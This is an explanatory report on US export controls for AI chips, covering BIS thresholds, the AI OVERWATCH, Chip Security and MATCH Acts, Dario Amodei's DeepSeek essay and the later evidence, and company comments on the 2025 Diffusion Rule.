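# Anthropic and other frontier AI labs on binding export controls for AI chips

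## How the United States controls AI chip exports, and what Congress may change

United States export controls on AI chips require companies to get government permission before selling the most capable AI processors to buyers in China and certain other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. BIS issued the first in October 2022 and has revised them repeatedly under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump. The companies that develop the most capable general AI models, often called frontier labs, have a direct stake because they buy these chips in very large numbers and their Chinese competitors want the same ones. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, has pressed for stricter controls since January 2025. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have taken different positions or said less about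 the controls. By December 2026, much of the argument had moved to Congress, whose leaders had agreed to put three chip bills into the annual defence bill.

### Why chips, and where the line runs

Building a frontier model takes skilled people, data, algorithms and compute, the computing power used to train and run the model. Compute is the easiest of these to control at a border because data-centre chips must be physically shipped, while algorithms can be emailed. Very few firms can make these chips. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates nearly all of the advanced ones. Supporters of controls also cite the chips' military importance. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*, Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation calls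 chips the foundation on which advanced militaries will be built.

BIS decides which chips need a licence mainly by calculating their performance. Its central measure, total processing performance, multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of roughly 15,800, above the main threshold of 4,800. A second measure, performance density, divides the score by the chip's area, so that manufacturers cannot avoid the rule by dividing the same processing power among smaller chips.

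Any published threshold encourages chipmakers to design products that fall just below it. The 2022 rule counted the speed of the links between chips, so Nvidia sold China the H800, a chip with slower links. BIS rewrote the test in October 2023, and Nvidia responded with the H20. That chip scores only about 2,370 on processing, but it has very fast memory, which matters a great deal for running trained models.

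A company that wants to export a chip above the control threshold applies to BIS for a licence. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy may review the application. If they disagree, the case goes to the interagency Operating Committee for Export Policy, and an agency that loses there can appeal, ultimately to the president. BIS announces in advance how it will treat each class of application. A "presumption of denial" means that it expects to refuse, while "case-by-case" review leaves the outcome open. The legal basis for this system is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the executive wide authority to choose which goods and destinations need a licence. The Act contains no list of forbidden chips, and it exempts BIS from most of the ordinary procedures for public comment and court review. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter.

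### Three reversals in nine months

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia in such a letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which in practice stopped the sales. In July Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences, and in August Commerce began to issue them, after the company agreed to hand over 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the far more powerful H200. Bloomberg Law's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) reported on 20 December that the administration was moving to approve the licences. A BIS rule of January 2026 then replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips scoring below 21,000, subject to a limit on memory speed. The H200 scores below that threshold, but the B200, part of Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, scores about 36,000.

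Congress did not vote on any of this. Export licenses have also not guaranteed sales. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s, though it still took in $2.4 billion in a quarter from less advanced chips in China.

How firmly a control holds depends on who can undo it:

| Form of control | Who can relax it | Example |
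|---|---|---|
| Licensing decision | Commerce, one application at a time | The H20 licences of August 2025 |
| Agency rule | BIS, by publishing another rule | The Diffusion Rule on worldwide chip exports, which BIS issued in January 2025 and rescinded that May |
| Statute requiring review by Congress | Commerce can still approve a sale, after notice and a wait | The 30-day notice in the AI OVERWATCH Act |
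| Statute prohibiting sales | Congress alone, unless the law expires or delegates the power to change it | The ban on Blackwell-class sales in the same Act |

A binding control here means one set by statute that Commerce cannot lift on its own. The qualification in the table's last row matters because the chip bills contain both expiry dates and delegated powers.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on 18 December 2025, the same month as Trump's H200 decision. "OVERWATCH" is an acronym taken from the full title of the U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports and Restrictions … Act* (2025). Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, introduced a companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), on 30 April 2026, with the Democrat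 Elizabeth Warren among the co-sponsors. The fullest recent House version is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Mast proposed adding to the House defence bill in June.

Mast's amendment sorts data-centre chips into two groups. "Covered" chips are those that score 4,800 or more, with a lower threshold for dense chips, and any with memory faster than 1,400 gigabytes a second, which includes the H20. "Restricted" chips are those with a score of 21,000 or more or a density of 21 or more, which includes Blackwell but not the H200. To counter the old practice of designing chips to fall just below a limit, the amendment also treats any chip that first went on the market after 1 January 2026 as restricted if it scores 4,800 or more. Nvidia could therefore keep seeking licences for the H200 but could not build a new chip for China that scored 20,000.

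BIS would have to refuse every licence for restricted chips. Before approving a licence for covered chips, it would have to send two congressional committees the application, the proposed licence, and certifications that the buyer does not support a hostile military and that the sale will not reduce the supply of chips to Americans. It would have to send these at least 30 days before approval, or 60 days at the height of summer. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the bill, emphasises the supply requirement, arguing that American firms should not have to wait behind Chinese ones for chips.

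Congress could block a sale by enacting a joint resolution within the 30 days. The resolution would need either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto, and a president whose administration proposed the sale is unlikely to sign. The delay and disclosure would probably have more effect than the formal power to block. Banks's bill, as introduced in April, kept the 30-day wait but omitted the blocking clause.

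The U.S. House of Representatives amendment would cancel existing licences for covered chips as soon as it became law, and would bar new ones until two weeks after Commerce had sent Congress a national AI strategy. The amendment sets no deadline for the strategy, so the administration would decide how long the freeze lasted. But the amendment would also let American companies that met security and ownership standards send chips to their own data centres in most other countries without a licence, provided that they kept at least half of their computing capacity in the United States.

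The Act's "18 months" is the length of a ban, though some reports describe it as a period of review. The review is a separate 30-day procedure. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, says the July version, written for the Senate's National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), extends the prohibition on the most advanced chips for 18 months. Faisal, whose article draws on Bloomberg's reporting of the December agreement, also says the Act bars Blackwell-class sales for "at least 18 months". *Tech* (2026), a news item reposted by Banks's office, adds that negotiators had cut the ban from two years.

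The House amendment's ban has no end date, but BIS could change the performance thresholds starting 24 months after the strategy reaches Congress, which may be where the two-year figure came from. To change a threshold, BIS would need to consult the committees, find no harm to national security, and win a majority vote of the Operating Committee, whose members all belong to the executive branch. So even without an end date, the ban would bind Commerce firmly only until the 24 months are up, and more loosely after that.

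With remote access, a Chinese company rents computing power over the internet and no chip enters China. The House amendment addresses part of this problem by requiring a licence to supply any firm whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a country of concern, wherever the chips will be located. A Chinese company would therefore need a licence to buy H200s for its own data centre in Malaysia, but a Malaysian cloud company could still buy them and rent them out. The July Senate version goes further. Before approving exports of the less advanced chips, Commerce would have to certify, among other things, that they would not "facilitate remote access by unauthorized parties". Faisal reports that the December agreement also has language, backed by Senator Dave McCormick, against Chinese firms' use of overseas data centres. A certification attached to an export licence is narrower than a ban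 on renting, and nothing in Banks's summary amounts to such a ban.

### The Chip Security Act

Smugglers can bypass a licensing system. Faisal reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that computers containing the company's chips were reaching China illegally. The Chip Security Act would address this by requiring a way to check where exported chips are. Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan offered the current House text in June as another *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

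Huizenga's text would give Commerce 210 days to study the options and a year to issue a final rule. Every covered chip going abroad would then need a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has diverted it. The term is broad enough to include on-site audits, regular attestations by a trusted American operator, and software location checks. The text does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or physical changes to the hardware.

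The software method uses a chip's response time to work out how far away it could be. An earlier draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), describes it as a "ping" through a trusted landmark server, a computer whose position is known. The server sends a challenge that only that chip should be able to answer and measures the delay before the answer arrives. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so an answer that arrives after 10 milliseconds must have come from within about 1,000 kilometres. Shenzhen is some 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least about 26 milliseconds to answer a Singapore server. A smuggler can only lengthen the delay, which makes it hard for a distant chip to pass as a near one.

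The method has several gaps. Slow networks make the location estimate less precise, and near a border, lawful and unlawful sites may be too close together to tell apart. An unplugged chip cannot respond, so a missing response can mean theft or a power cut. If a thief extracts the chip's secret key, another machine at the approved address can respond in its place, though the text lets Commerce require companies to report evidence of such spoofing. Timing also doesn't show who is using a chip, so a chip at its licensed location passes every check even if a Chinese lab is renting it from abroad. Because the requirement applies to exports and exempts chips inside the United States, a processor bought there and then smuggled out might never have entered the system.

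This bill is a fairly loose constraint on the executive. Commerce would choose the mechanisms, could vary them by region, and could waive the requirement after 30 days' notice to Congress if it found, among other things, an undue burden on American competitiveness.

### The MATCH Act

China can also make its own chips, and the MATCH Act covers the machines it would need. According to Faisal, the bill would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give partner governments 150 days to bring their own controls into line. Of the three bills, it requires the most from allied governments. Negotiators softened the servicing provision, so ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted tools in China instead of facing an outright ban. ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

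### Where the bills stood in early December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the AI OVERWATCH Act in January (w.media, *The House Foreign Affairs Committee advances the AI Overwatch Act*, 2026). By July, the committee had approved versions of all three bills with support from both parties. The sponsors then turned to the NDAA, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

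Senator Jim Banks announced on 14 July that the AI OVERWATCH Act was in the Senate's defence bill, the NDAA. According to a news item his office reposted the next day, however, all three bills would be in the manager's amendment, a package of changes agreed by senior senators, and Democrats had just voted against opening debate on the defence bill for unrelated reasons. Beijing objected within days, calling the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, but for the Senate, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still used the Armed Services Committee's text. A discouraging precedent is Banks's GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips. It passed the Senate in 2025, but Nvidia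 then lobbied, with White House backing, to have it removed from the final defence package.

In November 2026, allegations emerged of a Chinese intelligence operation aimed at Huang. Neither the operation nor any effect on Huang or Nvidia's sales has been proven. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described a new interim BIS rule as the first policy response to the allegations.

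The last approval the package needed was from Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. Scott first signalled support for the bills on 3 December, according to the Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the defence bill. As of 4 December, the leaders had not released the final bill, and neither chamber had voted on it.

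The administration had taken no public position on the three bills by mid-July, and Faisal mentions no White House commitment in describing the December agreement. Banks presents the AI OVERWATCH Act as putting Trump's own policy into law, and its thresholds for the H200 and Blackwell match the January rule. Once the measures were in the NDAA, Trump could stop them only by vetoing the whole defence bill. He vetoed the NDAA in December 2020 over other provisions, and Congress overrode him.

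## Dario Amodei's argument in "On DeepSeek and Export Controls"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* on 29 January 2025, two days after the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, caused American technology shares to fall sharply. He argued that this success made chip export controls more important, though some commentators took it as proof that the controls had failed. He expected the most powerful AI systems of 2026 and 2027 to need millions of chips, and thought the United States could still keep China from getting that many.

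Amodei had taken much the same position three weeks earlier in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, a Wall Street Journal article he wrote with Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term (Amodei and Pottinger, 2025). In the article, published on 6 January, they urged the incoming administration to combine faster development at home with strong export controls. They predicted that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering. They also wrote that Huawei's Ascend chips, the best made in China, were well behind Nvidia's.

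In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a general language model that it said had cost about $6 million to train. In January 2025 it released R1, which reasons step by step before answering. DeepSeek's app topped Apple's App Store, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC DFW, and Nvidia's shares fell about 17 per cent. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published the same day as Amodei's essay, took the opposite view, arguing that the controls might be speeding up China's progress.

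### Why cheaper training can raise spending

Amodei starts from scaling laws, the finding that models improve steadily as developers train them with more computing power. In his illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40 per cent and a $100 million model solves 60 per cent.

Better algorithms and hardware shift this curve. An idea that doubles efficiency lets a lab reach 60 per cent for $50 million instead of $100 million. The lab could keep the savings, but Amodei expects it to spend the full $100 million anyway, which on these figures would take it to about 66 per cent. He thinks labs do this because a more capable model is worth much more than the money saved. This would stop being true if customers stopped paying for better models.

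Efficiency gains also tend to spread. If an American lab has ten times as many chips as a Chinese one, and both adopt a method that doubles what each chip can do, the American lab still has ten times the effective computing power. This is the core of Amodei's reply to people who thought DeepSeek had made chips less important. The argument holds only if both sides get the method, and he expected American labs to adopt any of DeepSeek's methods that were new to them.

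The essay treats R1 separately because it came from a new stage of training. Developers first train a model on large amounts of text, then use reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model attempts problems, and training strengthens the reasoning that leads to correct answers. In early 2025 every company was spending little on this stage, so raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million brought large gains. A lab with a good base model could therefore match OpenAI's o1, the first prominent reasoning model, quite cheaply. Amodei called this a "crossover point" and expected it to pass quickly as companies raised their spending on reinforcement learning to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions.

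### Was DeepSeek-V3 unusually cheap?

DeepSeek's $6 million figure covered a single training run and excluded the research behind it. A popular comparison held that American companies had spent billions to do the same thing. Amodei disclosed that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, had cost "a few $10M's" to train, but declined to give an exact figure.

He then estimated what V3 should have cost if the usual trend had continued. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given capability fell about fourfold a year, or by a factor of 4^(*t*/12) after *t* months. That gives 2.8 after nine months and 4 after twelve, in line with his statement that a model as good as Sonnet should by then have cost three to four times less. V3 was also weaker than Sonnet, by a factor of two on the scaling curve in Amodei's estimate, which he considered generous to DeepSeek. He therefore expected V3 to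 cost about eight times less than Sonnet.

His dates suggest a somewhat smaller number. Anthropic trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months before the essay, but DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December, so the two runs were about 7 to 10 months apart. The table applies his fourfold rate and his factor of two to different gaps.

| Months between training runs | Expected fall in cost, equal quality | Expected fall in cost, V3's quality | Sonnet's cost if V3 was exactly on trend at $6 million |
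|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.2 times | 4.5 times | $27 million |
| 9 | 2.8 times | 5.7 times | $34 million |
| 12 | 4 times | 8 times | $48 million |

If Sonnet cost more than the amount in the last column, V3 was cheaper than the trend predicted. For example, if Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 would be slightly cheaper than predicted with a seven-month gap, but more expensive than predicted with a nine-month gap. The figures support Amodei's view that V3 was an expected point on a falling cost curve, but they are too imprecise to support his stronger remark that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

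The fourfold rate is uncertain too. Amodei's team estimated in 2020 that algorithms alone improved efficiency about 1.68-fold a year, and at that rate V3 would look like a real leap. But he also points out that Sonnet, released 15 months after the original GPT-4, outscored it on nearly every benchmark at about a tenth of the price, a drop of roughly sixfold a year. Prices also reflect profit margins and the cost of running a model, so they are an imperfect guide to training costs.

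### DeepSeek's chips and the two possible worlds

SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, had reported that DeepSeek owned about 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, worth around $1 billion. Amodei guessed that this was within a factor of two or three of what the big American labs had. The reported stock included H100s, which the United States had never allowed Nvidia to sell to China, so smugglers had probably supplied them. It also included H800s and H20s, which Nvidia had been allowed to sell there. Nvidia maintained that DeepSeek had complied fully with the controls.

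Amodei read this mixture as a sign that the controls were working, since DeepSeek would otherwise have bought only H100s. The inference is reasonable, but it shows only that the controls affected which chips DeepSeek bought. He also wrote that DeepSeek's resources were not much more limited than those of American companies, which makes it hard to argue that the controls had slowed DeepSeek much by then.

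Amodei's main claim was about access to millions of chips. In his view, the controls were never meant to stop a Chinese company from getting a few tens of thousands. Smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade, but $10 billion is hard to hide and $100 billion harder still. He expected AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost all things to need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. He expected several American companies to have the chips by then, but considered it uncertain whether China would.

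If China got the chips, both it and the United States would have powerful AI systems, a world Amodei called "bipolar." He thought China could then direct more of its talent and money to military uses and, with its large industrial base, take the lead. If China did not get the chips, the world would be "unipolar," with only the United States and its allies having such systems, at least for a while. He was unsure how long that would last, but a short lead might grow into a durable one because AI can help design better AI.

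Amodei concluded that "well-enforced export controls" were the only thing that could keep China from getting millions of chips. He wanted the government to ban the H20 and close loopholes faster. He did not ask Congress to put the controls into law.

### Objections to the argument

Brookings argued that scarcity fosters innovation, because Chinese engineers have to use computing power carefully, while American companies with an almost unlimited supply have little reason to. It said that when China eventually makes its own leading chips, it will have both the hardware and the efficient methods. Brookings lists Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft among its donors and says that donations did not influence the commentary.

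Amodei replied that the controls were not the main cause of DeepSeek's innovations, because the company was not especially short of chips. If DeepSeek had enough chips, its success is poor evidence either that controls spur innovation or that they hold China back. Amodei returned to the subject in a February 2025 interview with Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. He recalled that Anthropic had noticed early on that clever training methods could get around the slow links between H800s, so labs can evidently find such methods without a chip shortage.

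Amodei accepted in the same interview that Chinese chips would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years. He called that almost irrelevant, because he expected the critical period to come between 2026 and 2030. Much of this disagreement is about timing. People have good reason to worry that today's controls will strengthen Huawei if they expect transformative AI in the 2040s, but very little if they expect it in 2027.

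A lead in chips also protects a country less if its rival can steal the finished model. Amodei told Schneider that keeping state hackers out for two years would be "quite challenging" but possible with help from the government and from AI. He said that running a stolen model is fairly easy but using it to develop the next one is much harder. A thief would still need chips to run the model at scale, so export controls would still have some value after a theft.

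The forecast also depends on computing power remaining the scarce input. Amodei, whose company competes with DeepSeek, had little independent evidence for that in January 2025, but more is available now.

### How Amodei and Anthropic restated the case

In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei gave a reason for controls that the essay had barely mentioned. He argued that if the United States and China are level in AI, neither can slow down for safety, but if the United States is two years ahead, it could use perhaps six months of that lead to make its own systems safe. He thought two years was the largest feasible lead. He recommended banning the H20 and making the bans as broad as possible without covering harmless products such as games consoles. He again asked for stronger controls but did not ask for a statute.

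Amodei was less worried about Chinese companies renting chips in foreign data centres. He reasoned that the owner can cut off a renter at once, whereas a company that holds the chips can train one model after another. But he thought the United States would eventually have to stop the practice, at least at scale.

In January 2026, after Trump approved sales of the H200, Amodei told Bloomberg at the World Economic Forum in Davos that selling such chips to China was like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The comparison implies a ban but does not indicate whether Congress or the Commerce Department should impose it.

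Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published on 14 May, sets out the argument as company policy and describes two possible worlds two years ahead. In one, the United States has tightened its controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Beijing makes up the difference by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces and by selling it cheaply abroad. The choice resembles Amodei's between unipolar and bipolar worlds, but is set a year later.

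Anthropic's account of how China keeps up changed more. In 2025 Amodei took no position on reports that DeepSeek had used distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The 2026 paper gives two main explanations: distillation, and access to American chips through smuggling and foreign data centres. It describes thousands of fraudulent accounts that collect answers from American models. On chips, it cites a prosecution over the diversion of $2.5 billion worth of servers, and a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. Amodei had thought the renting of chips less urgent, but Anthropic now treated it as a loophole to close.

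Anthropic also gave a fuller answer to the claim that scarcity breeds innovation. It argued that finding better algorithms takes many experiments, and experiments take computing power, so the side with more chips should find more improvements. This advantage should compound as AI systems do more of the research themselves. The mechanism is plausible, though the paper gives more evidence that Chinese executives complain about chip shortages than that the shortages have slowed their companies' search for better algorithms.

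The paper recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action on foreign data centres and bigger enforcement budgets. The one new law it proposes would clarify that distillation attacks are illegal. It does not propose that Congress take away Commerce's power to relax chip controls.

*Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a sharp response in the newsletter ChinAI, accuses the company of something close to religious faith, in which it neither questions its beliefs nor considers contrary evidence. This is a little unfair, since Anthropic's paper does answer one of the main objections. The criticism is more justified when applied to how confidently Anthropic divides the future into two worlds and attributes the difference almost entirely to American policy.

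### The forecast against the evidence of late 2026

Amodei's forecast runs to the end of 2027, so it has a year left. So far, Chinese models have not fallen far behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how much earlier a public proprietary model had reached the same score as each open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download). DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind at its release in November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December. This weakens the essay's argument, because Amodei expected the small gap of early 2025 to widen quickly.

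Other measurements put the gap higher. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months for the best open-weight models since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* estimates a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones, which developers cannot train for. It also finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1, which fits Amodei's account better. All these comparisons leave out models that American labs have not released. The same three-month lag can also represent a larger difference in ability when progress speeds up.

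The hardware evidence does support Amodei's prediction that Chinese chips would not compete with American ones any time soon. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has computing capacity equal to about 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. The site is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has only about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's total output of computing power at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

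China also relies on foreign chips, however. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* ("China gets round US sanctions through the cloud", 2026), a Russian report, cites a South China Morning Post estimate that puts China's rented foreign computing power at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. On that estimate, China would reach the "millions of chips" that Amodei wanted to deny it, within the period he named and without smuggling. The narrow gap between models therefore shows that controls on selling chips were not enough to cut China off, but not what would happen if controls succeeded in doing so.

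Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents to examine distillation (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite*, AsiaOne, 2026). In one case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. This evidence neither supports nor weakens the essay, because nobody has measured how much distillation contributed and these sources are close to one side or the other.

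The most awkward evidence comes from Anthropic's own chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in what models can do. He adds that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so 81,000 of them running at 40 per cent of full speed would need about five weeks to perform 10^26. The Huawei site in Inner Mongolia is therefore big enough in principle for such a training run, if Huawei could make its chips work together well.

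This weakens the idea that chip controls can keep China from training frontier models. It is also in some tension with Anthropic's statement in May that most gains had historically come from using more computing power. But Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find better algorithms. That supports the argument in the May paper more than the one in the 2025 essay, which emphasized the number of chips needed to build a very powerful system.

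Chinese companies' own expectations suggest that compute still matters a good deal. In November 2026 Commerce introduced a rule restricting their use of foreign data centres, while American labs were tightening their defences against distillation. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects that interval to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) also reports delays to GLM-5.5, the next flagship model from Z.AI, another Chinese developer. These reports support Amodei's view that access to chips limits Chinese labs, although the two restrictions arrived together and it is too early to separate their effects. Even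 if the November rule does widen the gap between American and Chinese labs, Commerce can withdraw it.

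## The Diffusion Rule: what Anthropic and other companies told the government in 2025

In May 2025 Commerce withdrew the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the Diffusion Rule, before any company had to comply with it. The rule extended the licence requirement for exports of advanced AI chips, which already covered China and other countries of concern, to the whole world. BIS announced it on 13 January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, and gave companies until 15 May to comply. In those four months Anthropic asked the new administration to keep the rule and tighten it. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft asked for changes, and Oracle wanted the government to start again.

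The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted the rule to stop Chinese companies from buying chips through subsidiaries in third countries. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites credible reporting that they were doing this. BIS also wanted to influence where companies built the largest AI data centres. In its *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries. Most of the companies' objections concerned the location of data centres, not the controls on China.

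### How the rule worked

The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Tier 1 was the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would meet certain conditions. Tier 3 was China, Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, for which BIS kept its presumption that licence applications would be denied. Tier 2 was the other 150 or so countries, including Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India and Singapore.

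Chips could reach a Tier 2 country in four main ways. BIS set most of the limits in total processing performance, a measure on which Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800.

| Route into a Tier 2 country | Limit in the rule | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small purchases, with no licence | 26.9 million a year for each buyer | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licence | 790 million for each country, 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 |
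| Data-centre operator that BIS has approved for particular sites | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027, for each company in each country | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| Operator from the United States or another Tier 1 country that BIS has approved worldwide | 25 per cent of the company's chips in all Tier 2 countries together, and 7 per cent in any one | Depends on the company |

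BIS would normally grant ordinary licences until a country reached its cap, then refuse them. It could double the cap for a government that promised to protect the chips. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) points out that less powerful chips, including the H20, did not count towards the cap.

The cap also did not limit a country's total, because a single approved company could have installed 320,000 H100s in one Tier 2 country by 2027. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes this allowance as an incentive for foreign firms to adopt American standards, since approval required security commitments and a promise not to use the chips to violate human rights. BIS set these companies' limits about a year behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

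The rule would also have required American cloud companies to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. A company with a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 there. It could have put up to 250,000 in Tier 2 countries, with no more than 70,000 in any one of them.

The rule also covered the weights (the numbers learned in training) of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Based on Kaplan's later account, most of Anthropic's 2026 models would have fallen below that threshold.

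### What Anthropic asked for

In early 2025, the White House invited comments on a national plan for AI. *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* (Jones, 2025) reports that Anthropic was among the first technology companies to publish a response. In its 6 March submission, Anthropic (2025) made four recommendations about chip exports, two of which mentioned the Diffusion Rule by name. One of the four was to control exports of the H20, a chip that is good at generating text, which is a large part of the work of training reasoning models. When Anthropic commented on the Diffusion Rule itself on 29 April, it praised the restriction placed on the H20 that month and repeated the other three recommendations.

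Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) asked BIS to reduce the number of chips that a Tier 2 buyer could get without a licence. It argued that purchases of up to 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, created a smuggling risk because they needed no review and did not count against any cap. Anthropic did not propose a new number and suggested that the government committee that approves trusted buyers set it.

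Anthropic also wanted countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with the American government before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. They would have to align their export controls with America's, act against smuggling, and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military. In March Anthropic presented the agreements only as a requirement, but in April it also suggested them as a way for Tier 2 countries with secure data centres to buy more chips. In April Anthropic also wanted the agreements to address China's remote access to chips, although Amodei had been fairly relaxed about rented chips in his February interview with ChinaTalk.

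Finally, Anthropic asked for more funding and better monitoring tools for BIS, arguing that controls work only if someone enforces them. It did not say how much funding BIS should get.

Anthropic urged the administration to keep the rule and its May deadline in place while considering changes, because a delay would give Chinese companies time to stockpile. It pointed out that they had ordered $16 billion worth of H20s before the April restriction.

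Anthropic also warned in its comment that foreign subsidies and energy would draw data centres abroad, and that the United States could depend on foreign computing power within three to five years. It compared this with the loss of solar panel and battery manufacturing to China. Anthropic had an interest in the caps on foreign buyers, which would have left more chips for American labs that it described as short of them. But the rule would also have restricted cloud companies, including Amazon, one of Anthropic's backers.

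Some of Anthropic's evidence that export controls had slowed China was weaker than it looked. Anthropic cited Epoch AI's estimate that since late 2021, American labs had been increasing their training compute about fivefold a year, and Chinese labs only threefold. Over three years, those rates would make the gap almost five times wider. But BIS issued its first AI chip controls in October 2022, so they cannot have started a slowdown that began in late 2021.

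### How 30 front companies could collect 50,000 chips

Anthropic published a summary of its comment, *Securing America's compute advantage*, on 30 April 2025. In it, Anthropic warned that people could make repeated purchases just under the 1,700-chip limit. The rule was stricter than this suggests, because the limit applied to each final owner's purchases from all sellers over a calendar year. One company could not lawfully keep placing orders of that size, so a smuggler would have needed many companies.

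Anthropic did not work out how many, but thirty companies buying 1,700 H100s each would have 51,000, slightly more than a Tier 2 country's cap for three years. That is also close to SemiAnalysis's estimate of DeepSeek's entire stock of Hopper chips. At Anthropic's price, the 51,000 chips would cost about $1.2 billion. If the smuggler spread the purchases over 2025, 2026 and 2027, ten companies would be enough.

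This assumes that all 30 could pass as independent firms without Chinese parents. They would have to buy directly from exporters, because the exception excluded distributors. Each would have to sign a certificate that it was within the limit, and the exporter had to send that certificate to BIS within 30 days. Exporters also had to report any shipment of more than about 200 H100s. BIS would therefore have had the names of all 30 companies, and the scheme would have worked only if BIS staff failed to connect them or to check where the chips went.

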